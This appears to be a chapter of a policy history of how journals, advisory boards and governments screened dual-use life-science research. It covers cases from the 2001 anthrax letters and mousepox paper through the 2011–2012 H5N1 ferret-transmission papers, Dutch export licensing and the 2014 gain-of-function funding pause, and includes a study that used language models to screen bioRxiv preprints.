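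That autumn someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Officials said the culprit was probably a US-based microbiologist, which, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, made people doubt whether they could trust scientists. In July 2002 a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had built working poliovirus from material ordered by mail. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, presented it as proof that terrorists could make a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample.

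A National Academies committee later concluded that the polio paper had added little to virology and gave terrorists no obvious advantage. The committee thought the mousepox paper was riskier but did not say the journal should have rejected it. Australian scientific officials and the journal's editorial board had both considered it before publication and decided that, on balance, other researchers needed the information.

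The mousepox result is also one of the better arguments for screening papers as well as experiments. The team was working on pest control and did not expect what it found, so a committee reviewing its plans would probably have approved them.

Meanwhile the government was looking for ways to restrict unclassified information. In March 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information related to homeland security, without defining the term. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department drafted rules that would have extended its information controls to basic research. Scientists feared that officials would use the vague category to get around the classification rule in NSDD-189.

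Some of the pressure came from scientists, several of whom asked the ASM to let them leave critical details out of their papers in case terrorists used them. Defrancesco reported in *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny* that on 23 July 2002 Atlas wrote to Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, asking him to call a meeting of publishers. The ASM was unwilling to grant the authors' requests. Atlas told Congress that papers must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, because otherwise nobody could check it and errors would persist.

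### The editors' answer

By October 2002 the ASM had added a security check to its peer review of manuscripts on select agents, the dangerous microbes and toxins that the government regulates. Peer reviewers told the editor if they saw details that somebody might misuse. An editor who agreed, or was unsure, took the manuscript to the journal's editor in chief and the chair of the society's publications board. The chair could refer it to the full board for a decision.

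Atlas admitted that the people screening papers had no common definition of dangerous information. At the publishers' meeting, held at the National Academy on 9 January 2003, a White House official said the administration would welcome clear criteria for telling dangerous results from harmless ones. The editors and scientists who stayed on to draft a joint statement did not provide such criteria.

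The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) left each editor to decide whether the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighed the potential benefit to society. If it did, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not print it. The signatories included Wimmer and the editors of *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). Wimmer told *The New York Times* that scientists had been warned the government might "put the screws on" if they did nothing.

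The editors had accepted that some scientifically sound papers should not be published, which the ASM had come close to denying four months earlier. But the editors would decide which papers to withhold, and the government got no right to see manuscripts.

### The Fink report

The National Academies committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, wanted to start reviewing research much earlier. In the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, it pointed out that scientists discuss their results with colleagues and at meetings long before they submit a paper. It listed seven classes of experiment that others should review before the work began or, failing that, before anyone published it in full. These were experiments that would:

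- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

The committee proposed using the review system that had developed after Asilomar. About 400 institutions, most of them universities, already had biosafety committees registered with the NIH. These local committees would review proposed experiments first and send the difficult ones to a national committee.

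The Fink committee preferred to rely on scientists and journals to screen finished papers. It thought vague categories of sensitive information would drive scientists away from biodefence, and that this was a greater danger than accidentally publishing something harmful. It also argued that editors had to judge papers case by case, which regulations would do badly. Reviewers could use the seven classes to pick out papers for a closer look, but the classes gave them no way to decide which of those papers to withhold.

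The committee also proposed a federal board of scientists and security experts to advise on the whole system and, on request, on particular manuscripts. The government chartered it in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

### How often editors objected

Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures from publishers, and Hagmann (2003) obtained earlier ones from Atlas.

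| Publisher | Period | Manuscripts | Flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM | 2001–2002 | 14,000 | 2 | Both published with minor changes |
| ASM | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | Extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 (biology only) | 28 | None rejected on security grounds |

The Nature group flagged about one paper in 2,600, and the ASM flagged an even smaller share. In early 2003, *PNAS* editors flagged submissions more often, 20 in two months, but published all 20 unaltered.

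The ASM has since added to its procedure. Software now searches each manuscript for the names of select agents and other worrying phrases, and staff answer a set of questions about possible misuse. The editor in chief reviews anything they flag and may consult a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) found that the ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over such concerns, though it had printed some with an explanatory editorial. The study presumably does not count small changes as redaction, since in 2003 the ASM's editors required changes to some passages in a paper on botulinum toxin before it appeared.

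Most journals had no procedure. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by David Resnik and colleagues at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, who wrote to 400 randomly chosen life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on papers that others could misuse, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor who had handled such papers had never heard the term "dual use", and another seemed to think it meant using two methods of peer review.

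The low numbers may mean that few papers are dangerous. The director of the NIH institute that paid for much of the country's biodefence research reportedly said that the NIH had never decided in hindsight that publishing a study it funded was a mistake. But the NIH is not the best judge of its own grants. Rappert found the numbers surprising because the United States had added billions of dollars for biodefence after 2001, much of it for work on the microbes that worried people.

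The editors' own standard may also explain why they refused no papers. Nicholas Cozzarelli, the editor of *PNAS*, thought that any work useful to terrorists would also be useful against them. If so, an editor can find more benefit in a paper the more alarming it is, and will hardly ever conclude that the harm is greater. This seems a better explanation than the rarity of dangerous papers, since all 28 papers that the Nature group singled out passed.

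These rates are also far below the NSA's rate of 4% to 6% for cryptography papers. But authors sent the NSA only papers in the areas it had asked to see, while the journals' rates cover all submissions.

### Botulinum toxin in milk

In 2005 a government department tried to stop a journal from publishing a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. They had used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a potent nerve poison, into the American milk supply. They recommended better pasteurisation and compulsory testing.

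In autumn 2004, Wein had discussed the work with officials from the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and with the dairy industry. An HHS official then asked for the paper. Wein told CBS News that he sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem.

*PNAS* accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 May 2005. Stewart Simonson, the HHS assistant secretary for emergency preparedness, then wrote to Alberts that the paper was a "roadmap for terrorists", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Alberts delayed the paper while academy and government officials met to discuss it. A main question was how much of the toxin pasteurisation would destroy. Four weeks later the journal published the paper "as originally accepted", The Scientist reported.

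In an editorial printed with the article, Alberts argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from it about how much toxin to use. Simonson replied that if the academy was wrong, his department, HHS, would have to deal with the consequences. His complaint was fair, because the editors were deciding about a risk that others would have to manage. But HHS had already had the paper for months, which made the complaint less persuasive.

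A ban would have achieved little by then, because *The New York Times* had printed an article by Wein about the same scenario in May and *PNAS* could have withheld only the details. Wein thought it was right to wait and hear the government out.

### The 1918 influenza virus

The NSABB held its first meeting on 30 June 2005, just after the milk paper appeared. A few months later it had its first manuscripts to judge.

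The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people. By 2005, scientists working from preserved tissue had recovered and published five of the virus's eight gene segments. That October, *Nature* was about to publish the other three, and *Science* was about to publish a paper by researchers who had used all eight to rebuild the live virus at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency.

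Shortly before publication, the secretary of HHS, Michael Leavitt, asked the board to look at the work. The board unanimously supported publication and had the authors add an explanation of why the research mattered for public health and how they had kept it safe. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, resented the late request. He said he would have published the paper even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified it.

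The government could have made the decision earlier. The CDC is part of HHS, so the department could have reviewed the experiment before its employees began it, or restricted the results before they went to a journal. Instead, a new board had only days to consider finished papers, and the journals' editors were ready to ignore the board.

The case also shows a weakness in judging papers one at a time. The last three gene segments mattered as much as they did because the other five were already public. A participant at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) made the general point that if one paper explains how to get from A to B and a new one explains how to get from B to C, reviewers should ask whether it is dangerous to let people go from A to C.

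Reviewers have continued to choose publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists papers that editors or advisory bodies eventually cleared, on bird flu and on the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The NSABB had at first wanted two of the bird flu papers redacted.

### A sequence held back

In 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it, so the researchers withheld its genetic sequence, even though no official had asked them to and a journal would normally require it.

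The department told reporters that it had withheld the toxin's sequence at the request of federal agencies. In April 2014 it admitted this was untrue. Arnon had discussed the toxin with officials from the NIH, the CDC and other agencies in May 2012, but they had not asked him to withhold the sequence, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). The authors and the journal had therefore made the decision themselves, while the public believed the government had.

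The ASM had resisted such requests in 2002. In a 2014 editorial in an ASM journal, *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues treated the conflict between keeping data freely accessible and preventing misuse as a major problem that journals could no longer settle by always printing everything.

Federal scientists later found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, which undercut the reason for secrecy. The sequence has since been published.

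Withholding it was still a reasonable precaution in 2013 if the authors believed that doctors had no treatment. But doing so made the claim harder for other laboratories to check, and the claim turned out to be wrong in the respect that mattered most. Atlas had described this danger to Congress eleven years earlier.

### Preprints

All these cases depended on a journal having the paper before the public did. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put online before peer review, usually on a server such as bioRxiv, the main one for biology. The server's staff check it quickly and then release it. If a journal later objects to a detail, anyone may already have read it. In 2017 *Preprinting Microbiology* urged the servers to adopt the kind of security screening that microbiology journals already had.

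Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested whether software could do some of this work. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, certain laboratory techniques and terms from government policies. This left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. They then gave the 1,000 most recent to GPT-4.1, a language model OpenAI released in 2025.

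The model scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered types of dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five covered technical details that might help someone misuse the work. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion was 3 or more.

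They flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, or 23.2%, but the keyword search had already removed more than 95% of the biology preprints in the collection. If the 1,000 are typical of the 2,361, the method would flag about 1% of the whole collection. That is still more than 25 times the rate at which the Nature group's editors flagged biology papers between 2005 and 2008.

Much of the difference probably arises because a preprint could easily score a 3. The researchers told the model to give that score for clear indirect evidence, such as the choice of a particular test animal, even if the abstract reported no dangerous result. One of the pandemic criteria required only that the research involve a pathogen that might spread widely among people, which would cover much ordinary work on vaccines and surveillance. The researchers gave the example of a flagged paper on how a bat coronavirus infects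 cells. They called its public health purpose legitimate, and *PLoS Pathogens* published it in 2026.

The scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 preprints an average of 1.16 across all the criteria, while a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. Both models still scored these preprints higher than two comparison groups of 500 papers each. The average was 0.02 for bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had not selected and 0.001 for papers from a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. So the method can distinguish work on dangerous microbes from other work, but a keyword search can make most of the same distinctions.

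GPT-4.1's judgments also varied from run to run. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement across three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before relying on such scores and 0.67 for exploratory work. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and only eight reached 0.67. Agreement was lowest on routes for making or acquiring dangerous agents (0.33) and on details relevant to weapons (0.40), which are among the things a screener would most want to catch. Several criteria also have one name in the instructions to the model and another in the reliability results, so it is hard to tell which of them the model judged consistently.

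No large group of experts checked the flags, so nobody knows how many were false alarms or how many dangerous preprints the software missed. The software also screened only titles and abstracts, while the details needed to repeat an experiment are usually in the methods section. Newer models could screen whole papers and might well be more consistent, but someone would still have to decide what counts as dangerous.

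Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors tick a box if their work could be misused, and that journals publish abstracts freely but show the detailed methods of high-risk work only to researchers whose identity they have checked. Universities could use the software to decide which projects their biosafety committees should examine first. The team does not want the government to screen preprints. It is releasing its scored list of preprints so that others can check it, which is good scientific practice but also gives anyone looking for risky papers a place to start.

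Human reviewers are inconsistent too. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described the security review of a paper he had worked on. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. A journal editor can end such a disagreement by making a decision, but there is little time for that on a preprint server. Some developers of biological software avoid both journals and servers by posting their work on their own websites.

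## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The NSABB received two papers on H5N1 bird flu in October 2011. By January 2012, it had reviewed only six papers since its creation, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. It had never advised a journal to withhold anything until the bird flu papers.

### Two studies and their funder

Before these studies, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo each showed that it could. They altered the virus in different ways until it passed through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's virus was the milder of the two. Neither group showed that its virus would spread between people,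 or how likely the virus was to change this way in nature.

The NIH had asked for research of this kind. In 2006 it convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research, and the panel recommended experiments on how the virus might come to spread from person to person. The NIH then funded several projects, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, said its members had paid close attention to laboratory safety, but concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

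The projects matched at least two of the Fink committee's seven classes of worrying experiment, since they aimed to make a pathogen spread more easily and to change which species it could infect. In 2007 the NSABB proposed a framework for catching such research early, but Rappert notes that the government had not formally responded by late 2011. The NIH checked research in its own laboratories for possible misuse. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, wrote to a congressman that the agency had no equivalent check for outside grants when Fouchier and Kawaoka applied (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, 2012).

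Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and he used the code when he began the project. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, defended Fouchier in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Van der Bruggen said such a code makes scientists think about misuse, but they cannot use it to determine whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

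Officials became worried only in September 2011, when Fouchier announced his results at an influenza conference in Malta. He called one of his experiments "really, really stupid" and the outcome "very bad news". According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he also described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By the time anyone formally reviewed the work for potential misuse, both groups had finished their experiments and written their papers.

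### The first review

Fouchier had sent his manuscript to *Science* and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. Accounts differ on how the papers then reached the NSABB. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, traces the referral to the White House's national security staff, who saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to HHS, which asked the board for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors asked for the board's advice. Both accounts may be partly right, because board members later praised the peer reviewers, the journals and the government for recognising the danger before publication.

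On 12 October, eight board members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of e-mails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

The government wanted the board to assess how someone might misuse the research, weigh the risks and benefits of making it public, and recommend how to communicate it. The board did not have to decide whether the experiments should have taken place.

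Its members explained their reasoning in an article in *Science*, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wrote that if H5N1 began to spread easily and stayed as deadly as it was, it could cause a worse pandemic than the one in 1918. They admitted that the risk was hard to assess, because it depended on the intentions and abilities of people who might want to do harm, and on how well the public could defend itself.

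The members then treated the finding and the methods separately. Governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals so that they could prepare, and the journals could tell them this without publishing the methods. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction because he thought it was a slippery slope. He changed his mind after seeing evidence that others could repeat the work too easily. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication.

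On 21 November the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to say more about the purpose of the research and their safety precautions. HHS accepted the advice and announced it on 20 December as a non-binding request. The board had asked whether publication would do more harm than good. Journal editors had asked much the same question since 2003, but had hardly ever concluded that publication would do more harm.

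The editors of *Science* and *Nature* agreed to consider leaving out the details only if the government found a way to give them to the researchers and health officials who needed them. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) confirms this condition. Redaction therefore depended on controlled access, which did not yet exist.

### The voluntary pause

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make highly pathogenic bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, and on all experiments with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The NSABB counted 36 scientists in the pause, while Rappert gives 40. The NIH and the CDC said they would observe the pause too.

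The researchers had paused their experiments but not publication, though the two journals also held back the manuscripts. The NSABB had considered asking for a wider pause on publishing such results because it knew that other H5N1 transmissibility studies were close to publication. Its members compared the situation to the one before the Asilomar conference.

The scientists extended the pause, and by Rappert's account it lasted a year. It gave governments time to discuss laboratory safety and future research, but it could not settle what to do with the two manuscripts, because the experiments they described were already complete.

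### Why controlled access failed

Giving the missing details only to trusted readers was an old idea. Gregory Breit had done something similar with uranium papers in 1940, but he dealt with a fairly small group of American physicists. The people who might need the H5N1 details included virologists, vaccine developers and health officials around the world.

In 2007, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had published a proposal for a system of vetted users after he and his colleagues studied a scenario much like this one. He said he had told the NSABB about it, to no effect. Keim, the board's acting chair, replied that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job". Holdren later explained that the government had no system because the board had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. If officials had started on one after Steinbruner's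 warning, they would have had more than four years instead of four months.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to look for a practical answer. They could not settle who would choose the recipients, what qualifications to require, or how to keep the details secret once laboratories in many countries had them. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that one of the studies took place in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so no authority was both able and willing to decide who should get the information.

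Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the NSABB that freedom of information laws in other countries would make it impossible to set up selective access quickly. A foreign health agency that received the details might have had to release them to anyone who asked.

Export law was another obstacle. The American exemption for published information does not cover details withheld from a paper, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. In March 2012 the government warned, in a footnote to its new policy on dual-use research, that restricting publication could have consequences under export law. Redaction therefore made it harder to share the details with the people the board wanted to have them.

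Officials also worried that redaction might lead some countries to stop sharing virus samples, which would make it harder for researchers to see how H5N1 was changing. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO members had adopted an agreement on pandemic influenza. Countries where the viruses occurred would share samples, and those that received them would share the benefits of the resulting research. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their samples through an earlier WHO network. To officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, American redaction looked like a refusal to share useful knowledge.

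The Geneva group concluded that redaction was impractical for these papers. It preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review the safety of the altered viruses. It noted that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could probably work out what the journals had removed. This was a good argument against redaction, but it also supported the board's original fear that others could repeat the work.

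Most people at the meeting were influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. In a debate in the Dutch lower house on 8 March, Karen Gerbrands, a member of parliament, complained that the panel had too many virologists and hardly any security experts (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2012). The health minister, Edith Schippers, agreed that security experts still needed to examine the papers before publication.

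### The second review

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 at the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Its members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts, then questioned the authors and heard from other influenza experts. They also received a classified security briefing and some unpublished data on how H5N1 was spreading and evolving.

The most important clarification was about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. He explained that it killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, not when the ferrets caught it from each other through the air. Many people had not understood this from the first manuscript or from his comments in Malta. The authors had also explained more clearly how health agencies might use the results to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

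The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some further scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that neither paper would let someone cause harm in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that both spread through the air between ferrets and remained highly pathogenic. They expected the results to help with surveillance and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. But they warned Fouchier not to add information that would let anyone make a virus with both properties.

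The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus might already be both transmissible and dangerous, because they saw no good evidence that it was less harmful than the natural virus it came from. They also doubted the promised benefits, because H5N1 might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a newly transmissible strain before it spread. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said none of the new data had reassured him.

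The board had also changed its test. In the first review it recommended redaction because it thought the harm of full publication exceeded the benefit. In March it supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The new test made publication easier to approve, even without the new evidence.

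The members also had fewer choices than before. Officials had told them about the obstacles to controlled access, and redaction was no longer a practical option, so they could only recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access to some of the data. The 12 to 6 vote therefore does not show that two-thirds of the board thought full publication was the best policy. In the same report, the board urged the government to build a controlled access system quickly for future papers.

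On 20 April Collins announced that he and the HHS secretary agreed with both recommendations.

### Osterholm's complaint

Osterholm had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent the NIH a letter arguing that its officials had arranged the March meeting in a way that would produce its result. Someone leaked the letter to the press. The fullest summary is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes.

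He objected that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and had a stake in the outcome. Nobody who did H5N1 surveillance in the field had come to tell the board whether the data would help. Experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that affected countries would need major new resources before the data made much difference. He also called the security briefing incomplete and useless, partly because it ignored careless scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

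Osterholm thought the board had only postponed the problem. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in his manuscript, and Osterholm believed the board would face the same decision again when that result came before it. Ehrlich, who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter made valid points.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who oversaw the board's work, answered on 25 April. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she denied designing the agenda to produce a particular outcome and pointed out that Osterholm had not commented on the draft she sent him. She said that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance and control work. She considered the board's own members to be the impartial experts Osterholm wanted, and said many of them had found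 the security briefing thorough.

Osterholm and Patterson also disagreed about whether he had suggested experts to the NIH. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Osterholm had recommended several disinterested experts whom the NIH did not invite. Patterson wrote that the NIH had received no suggestions from him. Outsiders cannot judge the security briefing either, because it was classified.

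Patterson answered the charge of deliberate bias better than the charge of conflicting interests. The NIH had funded both studies and managed the board that reviewed them, and some board members depended on its grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the possible effect on his funding had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that funded the studies, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Even without any threat of retaliation, an agency that wants its research published is not well placed to run an independent review of whether it should be. Ehrlich later proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, in which the agency that funded a study could have only a limited role.

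### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government told Fouchier that, even with American approval, he needed an export licence before he could send his revised manuscript to *Science*. European Union rules from 2009, meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and technical information about them. The rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

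Schippers told parliament in March that she felt uncomfortable relying on an American board because the Netherlands had no equivalent. The export rules were the only legal tool Dutch officials had, although they were not designed for judging scientific papers.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for the licence. He argued that his work was basic research, and that the First Amendment would protect *Science* once it had the manuscript. But it could not protect him from Dutch law, and a government spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine equivalent to $102,000. After a meeting of experts and officials on 23 April, he applied under protest. The deputy minister responsible, Henk Bleker, approved the licence on 27 April, as Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012) reported.

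The Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish that it had never needed an export licence. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal and so went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. They also held that courts should read the exemptions narrowly and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified.

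This reasoning is hard to apply to biology, where researchers often study a basic question by trying to make something happen. Fouchier had added to the difficulty by describing his study both as basic research and as useful for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. He warned that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need licences across the European Union. The list also omitted H7N9, a bird flu virus that had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43, and Fouchier said the ruling would not affect his research on it.

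On 15 July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the government had been right. The court held that Erasmus had no case because it had applied for a licence and received one. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who wanted to test the rule would have to go to court either after a refusal or before applying, and either course could delay a paper for years.

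The Dutch government continued to apply the rule. In October 2015 Schippers told parliament that the court's decision left export controls in place and that researchers must check before publishing whether they needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2015). The government had also rejected a proposal from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences for a permanent, independent commission to advise scientists, saying that its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

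### A case for openness, or for earlier review

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in early May 2012, about seven months after the NSABB first received it, and *Science* published Fouchier's in full in June, after about eight months. Ordinary peer review would have taken up some of that time.

People who favour openness can argue that secrecy made the first review worse. The board recommended redaction while many people still misunderstood how deadly Fouchier's virus was, and it changed its advice after a wider group of experts discussed the work. Even Ehrlich, who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote that the secrecy had encouraged misunderstandings and inaccurate leaks. Trying to restrict the details also strained relations with countries whose help researchers needed, and probably would not have kept the methods from a skilled virologist for long.

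But this argument depends heavily on how the March meeting went. Six members still thought publishing Fouchier's paper was too dangerous, and the others could not choose controlled access. The evidence for choosing openness over redaction is stronger when the redaction is hurried and improvised than when governments have prepared for it.

The case that review came too late is stronger, and people on both sides of the publication debate accepted much of it. In 2006 the NIH already wanted experiments on how H5N1 might become transmissible. It could have asked then whether the knowledge was worth the risk, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, and what the researchers should do with the details if they succeeded. Relman described the timing of the review as "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By October 2011 the viruses existed, Fouchier had announced his results,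 and reviewers could change only the papers.

Early review would not have been enough on its own, because research can always produce results that its funders did not expect, as the mousepox study had. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's group was surprised when the virus became transmissible, and he therefore wanted scientists to keep checking for possible misuse throughout a project. But these groups had been trying to produce the result that surprised them, so a funder could at least have planned for it. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the US government issued a policy requiring earlier checks.

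It is still unclear whether publication was worth the risk. There is no public record of anyone using either paper to make a weapon or cause an outbreak. This is only somewhat reassuring, because biological attacks are rare anyway and the papers remain available to people with better tools than anyone had in 2012. Schippers told parliament in 2015 that such an attack was unlikely because an effective weapon was technically very difficult to make, but that the consequences could be very large.

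The benefits are also hard to measure. Supporters had promised better surveillance and help with vaccines. Three years after publication, Schippers wrote that knowledge from this kind of research could contribute to vaccines, antiviral drugs or diagnostic tests, but gave no example of one it had produced. Some influenza researchers have since credited such work with helping health agencies choose virus strains for vaccine development. Critics doubt that anyone can reliably predict from a virus's genes how it will spread.

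By 2015 the debate had moved from terrorism towards laboratory accidents, partly because of incidents and near misses with dangerous microbes in the United States. Screening a paper does little to prevent such accidents. It may discourage other laboratories from repeating an experiment, but the laboratory that did the work already has the virus.

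## Review of dangerous pathogen research before it is funded

By the time the NSABB saw the H5N1 papers, an audience in Malta had heard the main result, and the peer reviewers and editors had the methods. A funder can act before this happens. It also has more power than an adviser to a journal, because anyone who takes a grant accepts its conditions, as cryptographers found in 1980.

A funder has only a plan to judge, so it needs a definition that picks out experiments likely to produce something dangerous without including ordinary work that uses the same techniques on the same microbes. The US government has rewritten its definition several times since 2012, and most of the argument has been about which experiments it should cover.

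### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government issued its first general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was meeting to reconsider the bird flu papers. The policy covered research that federal agencies funded or carried out if the work involved one of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu, and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects. Most of these effects matched the Fink report's classes of experiment, but re-creating an extinct agent was new.

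Each agency reviewed its own projects. When a project met both tests, the agency and the researcher agreed on a plan to reduce the risk. They might change the experiment, add safety measures or decide how to communicate the results. If no plan could reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work, or refuse or withdraw funding.

Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that the government released two further documents in February 2013. One set up a special HHS review for H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The other was a draft of the September 2014 institutional policy, which made universities do the first round of screening. A scientist working with any of the 15 agents had to tell a university committee, which decided whether the work could have one of the seven effects. The funding agency then approved the plan for reducing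 the risk. The rules also covered a university's privately funded work on the 15 agents, and a university that ignored the rules could lose federal money.

A scientist could quickly tell from the list whether the rules might apply. But the list left out the mousepox virus, which had started much of the worry in 2001, and all coronaviruses.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, staff at the CDC may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a microbe a new or stronger trait. The pause applied to experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The government asked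 researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

The pause affected 21 NIH projects. The NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The NSABB spent much of the pause working out what should replace it, and the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017.

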